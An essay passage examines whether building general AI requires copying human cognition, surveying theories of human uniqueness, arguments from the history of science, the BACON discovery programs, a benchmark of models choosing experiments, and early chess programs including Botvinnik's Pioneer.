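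Language models, which have no evolved modules, show a related pattern. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that people and models tended to do better on the card task with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 80 rules about what people must or must not do and 80 arbitrary descriptions. All nine did better on the rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 100% of the rules right and 70% of the descriptions.

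This differs slightly from Cosmides's test, because a rule such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves" is not a bargain. The models also learned from text written by people, who may have the modules. But their results show that a system can learn this sort of pattern.

If Cosmides and Tooby are right about the mind, premise 3 is doubtful. The ability to do science would come from a great many mechanisms working together, most of which people can't observe in themselves. An engineer would have to find them one at a time, and those that help people choose a mate or avoid poisonous food would be useless in a machine.

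### Reasoning about relations

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) gives premise 3 much more support. Darwin thought that human and animal minds differ in degree, not in kind. Penn and colleagues accept that the human mind evolved in small steps, but they argue that there is now a large gap between what human and animal minds can do, and that much of it comes from one ability.

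They argue that many animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as one object being like another, but only humans reason about relations between relations. A young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest doesn't look much like a doghouse. To see this, the child has to think about the role of a home separately from the nest or doghouse that fills that role. The same ability would let people understand how a grandmother is related to a mother, or explain events by causes nobody can see, such as gravity.

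Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one test, an animal sees a pair of pictures that are either identical or mismatched. It then has to choose between two other pairs, one identical and one mismatched, and passes if it picks the same kind as the first. Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of this test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass just by judging how varied each display looks, and they cite an experiment with two baboons and two people as evidence.

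Both species learned the task with displays of 16 pictures. When the experimenters cut the number of pictures in the sample to two, the people did as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two pictures were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. The baboons may have been judging how varied the pictures were. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 4 bits for 16 different pictures, 1 bit for two different pictures, and zero for any number of identical pictures. So an animal that relied on variety would find two different pictures much harder to tell from a matching set than 16 different ones. The experiment tested only two baboons, but their errors fit this explanation well.

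Penn and colleagues describe the human ability as an approximation to Newell and Simon's physical symbol system. They think it probably belongs to a single "supermodule" that language, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds all draw on. They offer LISA, a neural network that Holyoak developed with John Hummel, as a partial model. LISA uses timing to keep track of roles. To represent "John loves Mary", its units for John fire in step with those for the lover, and its units for Mary fire in step with those for the loved one. Switching the timing gives "Mary loves John" without changing what the units stand for.

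Penn and colleagues' account of human evolution is very helpful to a top-down designer, because it identifies one high-level ability, describes roughly what it does, and comes with a program. But they don't claim that the ability is enough by itself. They think it reinterprets what older systems, shared with other animals, supply, so a designer who built only the supermodule would leave it with nothing to reinterpret. They also think language and other human skills need further specialisations.

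The paper appeared with replies, which *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008) describes as mostly vigorous opposition. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that Penn and colleagues might be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepted most of their description but said that it explained nothing. He argued that saying humans can represent higher-order relations only restates the difference, and that LISA doesn't explain why animals lack the extra machinery. This matters for copying human cognition because a designer who knows only what an ability achieves still has to work out how to produce it.

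Other critics doubted that the difference starts inside the head. Gentner and Christie (2008) agreed that relational ability is central but gave equal importance to language and other symbol systems. They think relational ability and symbol systems improve each other. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asked whether external symbols might produce the difference. Louise Barrett, drawing on Brooks, made a similar suggestion. For instance, people may be able to solve a logic problem by imagining overlapping circles only because somebody once drew such circles on paper.

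### Skills that nobody worked out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has developed this kind of view furthest. Patel raised Henrich's work with Sutton, using the example of Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for anyone to reason out alone. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich argues that humans owe their achievements mainly to cultural evolution, and that individuals are much less clever than they seem.

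One of his examples is cassava. Bitter varieties contain chemicals that release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, women scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but years of eating cassava prepared this way can cause chronic poisoning. Someone who reasoned carefully from what they could observe might well drop the extra steps as a waste of time, so it is safer to copy one's elders faithfully, even without knowing why they do it.

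Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%. On social tests, including learning a solution by watching someone, the children averaged about 74% and the chimpanzees about half that. This fits Henrich's view, but human reasoning develops a great deal after age two and a half.

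Technology can also improve without much understanding. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) had people move weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each person in a chain of five saw the last settings that the previous person had tried. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the start. This process is unlikely to explain the semiconductor, since engineers design chips from explicit theories. But people with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone had such theories, so the brain alone can't explain the semiconductor either.

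In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Cecilia Heyes argues that culture also supplies much of people's ability to learn from each other, which Henrich attributes to natural selection. She compares this ability to reading. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved a module for it, yet skilled readers have a brain area that responds especially to written words. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds are also largely skills that each child learns from other people. Studies of deaf people in Nicaragua give her some support. Those who had learned an early form of the country's new sign language, which had few signs for mental states, were poor at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do, and improved once they had learned such signs. Heyes's account of language is much more controversial, because many linguists think children are genetically predisposed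 to learn it.

These theories place the mechanism in premise 3 outside the individual mind. Copying one person's reasoning would miss most of what makes science possible, because so much of it is knowledge that other people have found and written down. The theories could help a top-down designer somewhat, because if people learn high-level thinking through teaching, then somebody has already described parts of it, as with column addition. But a teacher can rely on a pupil to fill in what the lesson leaves out, so a machine that learned this way would be closer to Turing's child machine than to McCarthy's airport program.

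Culture can't be the whole answer either. Several families have raised chimpanzees at home, and none of the animals learned to talk. Heyes accounts for this with a set of modest genetic differences, including humans' friendlier temperaments, greater attention to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory.

### More of the same capacity

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi think that an increase in general capacity explains most of the difference between human and animal intelligence. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), they argue that humans can process more information than other animals and share more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They don't think evolution had to add a new kind of mechanism.

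A difference in amount can still look like a difference in kind. Comparing a bird with a nest requires keeping two things in mind. Seeing that the bird is to the nest as the dog is to the doghouse requires keeping four things and two relations in mind. An animal that could keep only two or three things in mind would fail at every analogy of this sort, and might seem to lack a module for analogies.

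Penn and colleagues reject this explanation. They found it hard to get a neural network to keep roles separate from what fills them, and concluded that a bigger brain was unlikely to acquire the ability by accident. Holyoak's own later work makes this less convincing. He, Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on most of a range of analogy problems, though nobody had built in a mechanism for roles. Other researchers found that such models did worse when letter puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, so their ability was less general than people's. GPT-3 had also learned from human writing, which is full of analogies. Even so, its results show that a large network can learn a good deal of relational reasoning from examples.

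In his essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell takes the opposite view from Cosmides and Tooby. He argues that the brain starts with a learning method, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple built-in circuits, and learns all its important mental procedures from experience. His most striking evidence is an experiment in which researchers redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed the kinds of cells usually found in visual areas, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as normal. Cannell also points to blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening for the echoes, and who process these sounds mostly in brain areas that other people use for vision.

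Cannell adds that genes can hold only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or six billion bits. The brain has a hundred trillion connections, so even if the genome did nothing else, it would have only one bit for every 16,000 or so connections. Genes therefore can't specify the wiring one connection at a time. They could still specify useful modules compactly, and Cannell grants that the same areas appear in the same places in every brain, which seems to be evidence for modules.

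The ferret experiment suggests that ferrets are general learners too. If so, general learning can't be what sets humans apart, and Cannell's view must add greater capacity, culture, or both to explain human uniqueness. But his view has done well as advice to engineers. He predicted that simple designs with general learning were a path to AGI, perhaps the only one, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 have come from that path.

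In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes a more speculative proposal in the same spirit. He starts from the puzzle that language models know far more than any person but still make silly mistakes. By his rough figures, GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many adjustable connections as the brain. To get human-like thinking without copying how people think, he suggests building far larger networks and training them in unusually big steps on small, varied and carefully filtered data. He expects them to perform badly until near the end of training and then to generalise as people do.

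Gwern also lists facts that are hard to explain with a simple capacity theory. Brain size has a surprisingly small effect on intelligence among people, ravens do remarkable things with tiny brains, and children can have half their brain surgically removed and still develop well. He takes these facts as a sign that the brain has far more connections than it needs. They might equally mean that capacity depends on something other than size, in which case the theory needs a better way to measure capacity.

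### Reasons for other people

Even if deliberate reasoning is what sets humans apart, its origin raises another difficulty. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved so that people could justify themselves, persuade others and judge the reasons others give them, rather than to help people reach the truth on their own.

This would explain why people are so lazy and biased in their own favour when they reason alone. In a 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, people solved some problems and gave their reasons. The experimenters later showed them one of their own arguments as if it were somebody else's. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected it. Groups can do much better than individuals for the same reason. When David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave people Wason's cards, 9% solved the puzzle alone, but 75%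 of groups did after discussing it.

A designer who copied one person's deliberate reasoning might therefore copy a talent for defending whatever conclusion that person reached first. It would be better to model a discussion in which several reasoners look for faults in each other's arguments. Some people, especially mathematicians, do reason well alone. Mercier and Sperber would say that these people have learned to anticipate objections, which seems plausible but is hard to test.

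### What survives of premise 3

Only Penn and colleagues describe something close to the mechanism the reply depends on. Cosmides and Tooby describe too many mechanisms. Henrich and Heyes place much of what matters in other people and what they pass on. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, there may be no special mechanism to describe, and an engineer should build a bigger learner.

Some mixture of these accounts seems most likely. Greater capacity may have let people keep track of relations between relations, and language and teaching may then have made them far better at using that ability. On this view, relational reasoning would be real and important, but a capable learner would acquire it. A designer could still try to build it in directly, which might save a lot of training. But premise 4 would no longer follow from premise 3, because modelling the learner, or giving it what people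 have already worked out, could produce the same ability.

Patel's point that we should study what sets humans apart from other animals still stands, and so does part of Sutton's. If the human brain is mostly a larger version of a primate brain, someone who understood how a squirrel learns might have much less left to explain than we would expect from achievements like the moon landings.

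## The argument from the history of science

Physicists know what makes stars shine, and they predicted how a nuclear explosion would behave before anyone had seen one. Our ancestors didn't need such knowledge to survive. Defenders of the top-down approach conclude that humans have a general way of creating explanations, and that designers should find out how it works and build it into a machine. Opponents also cite history, pointing out that aircraft succeeded without flapping their wings and that steam engines ran for more than a century before anyone had a science of heat.

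### Deutsch's case for theory first

The physicist David Deutsch makes the fullest case for copying. In "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including whatever a brain does. But he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years, and he blamed bad philosophy. In his view, people are unique because they create new explanations. They do this by what the philosopher Karl Popper described as conjecture and criticism, which means guessing and then looking for faults in the guesses. He argues that nobody can program this without knowing in detail how it works. *Aeon Magazine* (2014), a blog post about the essay, quotes him comparing such an attempt to expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build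 them tall enough.

Deutsch thinks AI researchers have relied instead on induction, which means deriving theories from repeated experience on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* (2019) reproduces his main objections from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Most scientific theories are about things nobody has experienced, such as the inside of a star or a billion years. Science also predicts unprecedented events, such as the explosion of the first atomic bomb. In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch adds that he wasn't surprised when the year began with "20", even though he had seen it begin with "19" on thousands of consecutive days.

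In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) makes a similar complaint about Bayesian updating, the practice of revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. He says it can adjust existing guesses or choose among them, but can't produce a new one. A programmer can't get around the problem by specifying what the program should output. If someone wanted a program to explain dark matter and listed the acceptable explanations in advance, they would already have done the program's work.

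The dark matter argument is the weakest of these, because people can often recognise a good explanation without having thought of it. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, an online discussion of the essay, one reader pointed out that a program could generate hypotheses, work out what they imply and check this against existing data. Another replied that generating them at random would take too long, as it would for a Go program to consider every possible sequence of moves. That is true, but the difficulty is then one of efficient search, which engineers might solve without a theory of explanation.

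The calendar example works only against crude induction. Readers in the same discussion brought up Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning that considers every program that reproduces the data so far and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose a learner has seen all the years from 1900 to 1999. "Add one each year" fits them, and so does "add one each year, but go back to 1900 after 1999". If stating the exception takes 20 extra bits, the plain rule gets about a million (2²⁰) times the weight, and the learner expects 2000 even though it has never seen a year that begins with "20". No computer can do the full calculation, so real learners can only approximate it. The short program does predict something new, which Deutsch thought induction couldn't do, although he could also object that it doesn't explain what calendars are for.

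Deutsch's own account of knowledge creates a bigger problem for his advice to engineers. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* compares conjecture and criticism to natural selection, in which genes vary blindly and the badly adapted ones die out. Natural selection produced human minds without any theory of explanation, and Deutsch calls this the only known case of thought arising anywhere. He considers repeating it by evolving programs with ape-like minds in a simulated world, but objects that this would be monstrously cruel. That is a good reason not to try, but it doesn't show that understanding has to come first.

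Deutsch also infers from Popper that all thinking beings, human or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. If natural selection counts as an example, the requirement is very loose, and a language model that proposes many proofs while a checker rejects the bad ones would seem to meet it. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* says that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) will never lead to AGI because it generalises from patterns instead of conjecturing, but that distinction is hard to maintain once such a network tries things out and discards the failures.

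The slow start of science is awkward for Deutsch too. He thinks people could already create explanations hundreds of thousands of years ago, because nobody can imitate a complicated new skill without guessing what each action is for. He says they then made almost no progress because early societies suppressed innovation in their children. Henrich's cassava example suggests a simpler explanation, that people can imitate without understanding and had little science because they hadn't yet inherited the knowledge and tools it required.

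Deutsch reasons that the answer can't be very complicated, and that a single idea may be all that is missing, because apes lack this ability and their DNA differs little from ours. One reader objected that chimpanzees may have three of four necessary ingredients and humans all four, in which case the fourth would be small but useless without the others. Penn and colleagues made a similar point about their supermodule.

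In 2019 Deutsch wrote that programmers would have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Programmers kept using this method, and their programs now prove conjectures in mathematics. Deutsch can answer that such programs don't choose their own problems, which he considers essential. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his reply to a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested. Deutsch would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. So he would accept a machine based on what it did and how it explained its work, whether or not its builders had started from a theory of explanation.

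### Larson and the wet street

The computer scientist Erik Larson argues more narrowly in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that nobody knows how to program abduction, the inference from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The term comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. TechTalks' *Abductive inference* gives the example of someone who sees a wet street. Rain seems likely, but the sun is out and the sidewalk is dry. The person then sees a street-washing truck and concludes that it wet the street. Larson thinks AI researchers have programmed only deduction and induction, and that no combination of the two produces abduction.

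Programmers have written programs that do what they call abduction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is to find a hypothesis *H* that is consistent with a theory *T* and, together with *T*, entails an observation *O* (`T ∧ H ⊨ O`). In the street example, *T* would contain the rules that trucks wet the road and that rain wets both the road and the sidewalk. The hypothesis "a truck came by" then entails a wet road, while "it rained" conflicts with the dry sidewalk. Larson knows of such programs and dismisses them as deduction in another form.

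The disagreement is partly about what "abduction" means. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) documents that Peirce used the word both for forming a hypothesis and for choosing one. Programs have been choosing among hypotheses for decades. Larson has a better case if he means forming them, since the program can suggest a truck only because somebody put trucks into its theory.

According to a review from the Independent Institute, the book argues that computers don't have human-level intelligence because such intelligence requires abduction and no one knows how to program abduction. The reviewer doubts the first premise because researchers don't agree on what abduction is. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a machine could learn to form hypotheses without anyone knowing how to program it to, as neural networks learned to recognise faces.

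### BACON rediscovers Kepler's third law

Simon didn't accept that discovery was beyond programming. In the late 1970s Patrick Langley began a series of programs called BACON, which he developed with Simon and others, to find scientific laws by the same kind of rule-guided search that the General Problem Solver used on logic. Three of its rules are enough for a famous case:

- If a quantity has the same value every time, report it as a law.
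- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, compute their product.

Johannes Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to go round, *P*. Wolfram (2019), in *Rediscovering Kepler’s Third Law*, lists modern figures for the planets, with *D* in multiples of the Earth's distance. With *P* in years, the search goes like this:

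| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (*D*) and its period (*P*) rise together, so the program forms the ratio `D/P`. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets `D²/P`. That product rises as `D/P` falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets `D³/P²`, which is the same for all three planets. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law.

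With another decimal place, Jupiter's last figure is 1.001, so a program has to tolerate small discrepancies to find the law in real measurements. According to AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and automated experimentation*, the 1977 version of BACON couldn't handle noisy data and worked on laws its programmer had simulated. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (2020) still credits BACON with recovering Ohm's law of electrical resistance, Snell's law of refraction and the conservation of momentum, among others.

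Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that BACON's creators had done the hard part before the program started. Kepler had a mass of data open to many interpretations, whereas they used hindsight to give the program just two columns of numbers. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) explains that Kepler started with a list of where the planets had appeared in the sky at various times, as seen from the Earth, and had to guess that *D* and *P* were the right quantities to extract from it. According to *Effective Equations in complex systems* (2019), his faith in mathematical harmonies and in Copernicus's theory guided him. He would have had little reason to work out each planet's distance from the Sun unless he already believed that the planets went round it. He found the third law only in 1618, 13 years after finishing his work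 on Mars.

In a partial reply, Simon and Yulin Qin gave fourteen people the same two columns in 1990 without telling them what the numbers were, and four found the law. So ordinary people can do what BACON did using ordinary search, and Simon could fairly say that this part of Kepler's work needed no special genius. But the result also supports his critics, because if a student can find the law in the columns, getting the columns must account for much of Kepler's achievement.

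Chalmers and colleagues also argued for a stronger claim, that a mind can't have a separate module that prepares descriptions and passes them on, because deciding how to describe a situation and reasoning about it are one process. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, disagreed about analogy. They defended dividing it into stages and held that the stage that matches two descriptions works the same way whatever the subject. Dividing analogy into stages seems right as a way to do research, and by the same reasoning BACON can be a good model of one stage of discovery, though it leaves the other stage unexplained.

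Later programs did more of the scientist's work. STAHL, by Jan Zytkow and Simon, reconstructed Lavoisier's theory of oxygen but couldn't weigh competing hypotheses or ask for more information. KEKADA could do both, and it retraced a discovery by the biochemist Hans Krebs. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson's program recovered laws of motion from tracking data, which is closer to what a scientist starts with. But *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a program that rediscovers Kepler's third law from 13 planets and dwarf planets, and that program, too, was given the periods and distances.

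BACON shows that people can describe some steps of scientific discovery well enough for a machine to follow them, so Larson's claim is too sweeping. But BACON supports Deutsch's view very little, because its programmers decided what the data were about, and that is the step he calls conjecture.

### Wings and steam

In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the best-known version of the argument from flight, that people learned to fly when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. The argument counts against copying birds, but it gives little support to building AI without a theory, because even in this version theory gets the credit for flight.

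The Wright brothers watched birds, and in 1900 Wilbur wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers built gliders with wings that twisted. Four decades later Orville said he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician, whose trick is easy to see once you know what to look for. Whichever brother is right, they took from birds at most a way of controlling roll, not the flapping, and later designers got the same control from hinged flaps. In Marr's terms, the problem of staying level carried over from birds to aircraft much better than the mechanism birds use to solve it.

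The Wrights used theory too, though it wasn't very deep. The formula for lift at the time was `L = k × V² × A × C`, where *V* is the airspeed, *A* the wing's area, *C* a number that depends on its shape and angle, and *k* a constant for the air. Engineers generally took *k* to be 0.005. The Wrights' 1901 glider lifted far less than this predicted, and they eventually settled on about 0.0033, which meant the accepted value had overstated lift by about half. They also built a small wind tunnel and measured *C* for many model wings. The formula and measurements didn't explain why a wing lifts. Physicists were only beginning to work that out, and designers didn't have a practical theory of it until well after the first flight in 1903. The Wrights therefore had a formula and good measurements before they flew, but most of the explanation came later, whereas Deutsch writes in *The Beginning of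 Infinity* that people found good explanatory theories of flying "and then they flew – in that order".

The history of the steam engine gives more support to the opponents of theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first general analysis of such engines until 1824, and thermodynamics took shape around 1850. But Newcomen's engine worked by condensing steam in a cylinder so that the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and scientists had been experimenting with vacuums and air pressure since the 1640s. It isn't clear how much of their work Newcomen knew. James Watt certainly understood the engine he was improving. He measured how much steam a model engine used, found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after every stroke, and in 1765 thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel.

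Engineers then learned from theory what they couldn't learn from tinkering, that no heat engine can turn more than `1 − T_cold/T_hot` of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines managed around 1%. Anyone who knew the formula would have seen how much more efficient engines could be, and that hotter steam would raise the limit.

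In both cases people succeeded with partial knowledge and quick feedback, such as seeing whether a pump cleared the mine. Deutsch's comparison with skyscrapers fails because AI developers get feedback too. They test each new model on the abilities they want, whereas builders of skyscrapers aren't trying to fly and never find out whether one design comes closer to flying than another. Deutsch would say that the developers' tests measure the wrong thing. Brooks also uses flight in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, where he compares human-level intelligence to the Moon. Winged aircraft could never have reached it, and he notes that two hundred years ago nobody could have said whether chemical rockets would. One can evidently use flight to support almost any view of AI by choosing a different part of its history, so AI's own history is better evidence.

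### Copernicus, Darwin and the loss of special status

The *Nature* commentary by Chen and colleagues ends with a different appeal to history. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, Copernicus displaced humans from the centre of the cosmos, Darwin displaced them from a privileged place in nature, and Turing suggested that human intelligence might not be the only kind. The passage implies that people who think humans are special have been wrong before and are probably wrong again. Sigmund Freud made a similar list in 1917, ending with psychoanalysis.

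Two or three cases picked because they fit don't establish a trend, and the first doesn't fit very well. The historian Dennis Danielson has argued that before Copernicus people saw the centre of the universe not as a place of honour but as the bottom, where heavy and corruptible things collected. There are also counterexamples. In the eighteenth century William Herschel, the discoverer of Uranus, assumed that the Moon and even the Sun had inhabitants, largely because he thought they resembled the Earth. He went badly wrong by refusing to treat our own situation as special.

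Darwin showed that humans descend from other animals, but human minds could still differ from theirs as much as Penn and colleagues think. Turing is also an odd fit for the list because he was proposing a way to think about machines, while Copernicus and Darwin had theories about how the world is. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the Daily Nous article, observed that Turing's 1950 paper uses the word "intelligence" only once after its title.

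Deutsch dismisses this argument, listing the idea that human pride is misplaced among the excuses AI researchers make for their lack of progress. He goes too far, because someone can doubt human uniqueness for good reasons. But if the pattern is real and human minds are just one kind of intelligence among many, then copying them isn't the only way to build another, and we still wouldn't know whether it is a good way.

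### A model that chooses experiments

Deutsch and Larson both imply that a machine can't have scientific judgement until somebody works out what it consists of. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgement by giving language models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The model or expert described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote the code, ran it and reported back, so programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use one powerful AI chip for up to 40 hours.

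Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much of that time each contestant needed to reach the same score. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

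Langley and Simon had to write BACON's rules for what to try next. Opus 5.5 learned to choose experiments in training, without such rules, although its training text must have included many scientists' descriptions of their work. Some good scientific habits also appeared without being programmed. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, spend longer thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed the results that would make it abandon an experiment. This seemed to make the model about 38% more efficient, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no gain.

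The models were notably weak at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

The contestants also had help that working scientists don't get. Someone else had chosen the problem, and they could see a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, in about 1,600 further experiments from the models' best attempts, or in the experts' submissions. So the test doesn't support the idea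 that people invent and models don't, but it doesn't refute Deutsch either, because the problems could be solved well without a new idea.

Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark to measure something closer to the choice of problems. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Before the raters discussed the proposals with each other, their scores matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. Because researchers disagree this much, a designer who wanted to write down how scientists recognise a promising problem would first have to choose which scientists' judgments to use.

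## What happened when AI programs copied human experts

Chess is a good test of whether copying an expert's thinking is a good way to reach the expert's level. It is usually easy to tell which of two chess players is better, because they can play a match, whereas researchers often disagree about which research proposal is better. Psychologists had also studied how chess players think before anyone had a strong chess program.

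In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which he asked chess players, including several grandmasters, to think aloud while they chose a move. The best players considered better moves than good amateurs did, but they didn't examine many more positions or look much further ahead. Later studies found that stronger players do search somewhat deeper. Even so, a master seriously considers only a handful of moves and hardly notices the rest.

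### A few moves or all of them

The mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a chess program to look ahead in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Full-width search, which he called Type A, examines every legal move and every reply to a certain depth. Selective search, or Type B, examines only the moves that look promising, as a master does.

The number of move sequences in a full-width search grows quickly with depth. A chess position has about 40 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means examining 40⁶ sequences, or about 4.1 billion. A program that considers only three candidates at each turn examines 3⁶, or 729, but it will miss the best move if that move isn't one of its three candidates.

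The chess program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described in 1958 used selective search. They gave it a few goals, such as protecting its pieces and controlling the centre of the board. For each goal, it listed moves that would help, examined only those, and played the first one it rated good enough. This is much like how a sensible beginner thinks, but the program played only at a weak beginner's level. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

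The same page credits Newell and Simon, and several others working independently, with inventing alpha-beta search, which later made full-width search practical. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then looks at a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen. It can reject the second move without looking at the other replies, because one good reply is enough to make the move bad. If the program happens to examine moves in a favorable order, this reduces the 4.1 billion sequences to about 128,000, and the program still chooses a move as good as if it had examined them all.

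### Botvinnik tries to program himself

Mikhail Botvinnik was unusually well qualified to copy a chess master's thinking, because he was an engineer and had first become world champion in 1948. After losing the title for the last time in 1963, he set out to build an "electronic grandmaster", according to *Mikhail Botvinnik*, a page from the museum of FIDE, the international chess federation.

His program, Pioneer, started with a target for a piece, then looked for the path the piece would have to follow to reach it and for other pieces that could help or get in the way. Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990) describe how it grouped such pieces and paths into chains and used masters' techniques to decide which moves to ignore. They conceded that Pioneer was too slow for tournaments, but said it chose moves the same way as a highly rated player.

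In *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style*, the chess programmer Hans Berliner found very little evidence for this. He pointed out that Botvinnik had never published a single game played by Pioneer. Botvinnik had set 60 problems for his future program, but only one appeared among the examples in his 1984 book. In the published analysis of that problem, a pawn captured a king, which is illegal. In a later example, the program stopped analysing just before its opponent could give check and win a rook.

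Berliner was a rival and clearly angry, but he wasn't hostile to the aim. He had spent years on human-style programs, and he admired Botvinnik's 1970 book for describing precisely some of what top players see immediately. His most useful objection concerns one endgame position. He estimated that a program would need 20 pages of specially written knowledge to judge it correctly without searching, whereas looking at about 20 more positions would probably settle the matter. Thousands of other situations would need similar amounts of code. He thought a plan was useful only when combined with a search that could find its flaws.

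The journalist Frederic Friedel (2020) describes a visit to Botvinnik's team in 1982. The visitors showed the team a position from a 1913 game that Alexander Alekhine had won by sacrificing his queen, but Friedel had removed one white pawn so that the sacrifice would lose. Botvinnik noticed, but his programmers worked through their method on paper and announced that Pioneer would definitely find the sacrifice in under two minutes. Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, they could explain a choice convincingly whether or not the explanation was right.

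Botvinnik had trouble getting computers and programmers, so Pioneer wasn't a fair trial of everything he knew. But Berliner reports that the organisers of the 1989 computer world championship offered Botvinnik a machine 100 times faster than his own, with an expenses-paid trip to prepare the program, and that he refused.

### Full-width search and Deep Blue

By then most leading programmers had given up selective search. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, dates the change to about 1969 and credits it to David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University, though their first full-width program to win a tournament, Chess 4.0, appeared in 1973. He says programmers made the change because the selective programs sometimes threw away good moves. Kaissa, a Soviet full-width program, won the first computer world championship in 1974. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a later version of Slate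 and Atkin's program as the model for generations of others. That version stored positions it had already examined, so it didn't have to analyse them again when the same moves came up in a different order.

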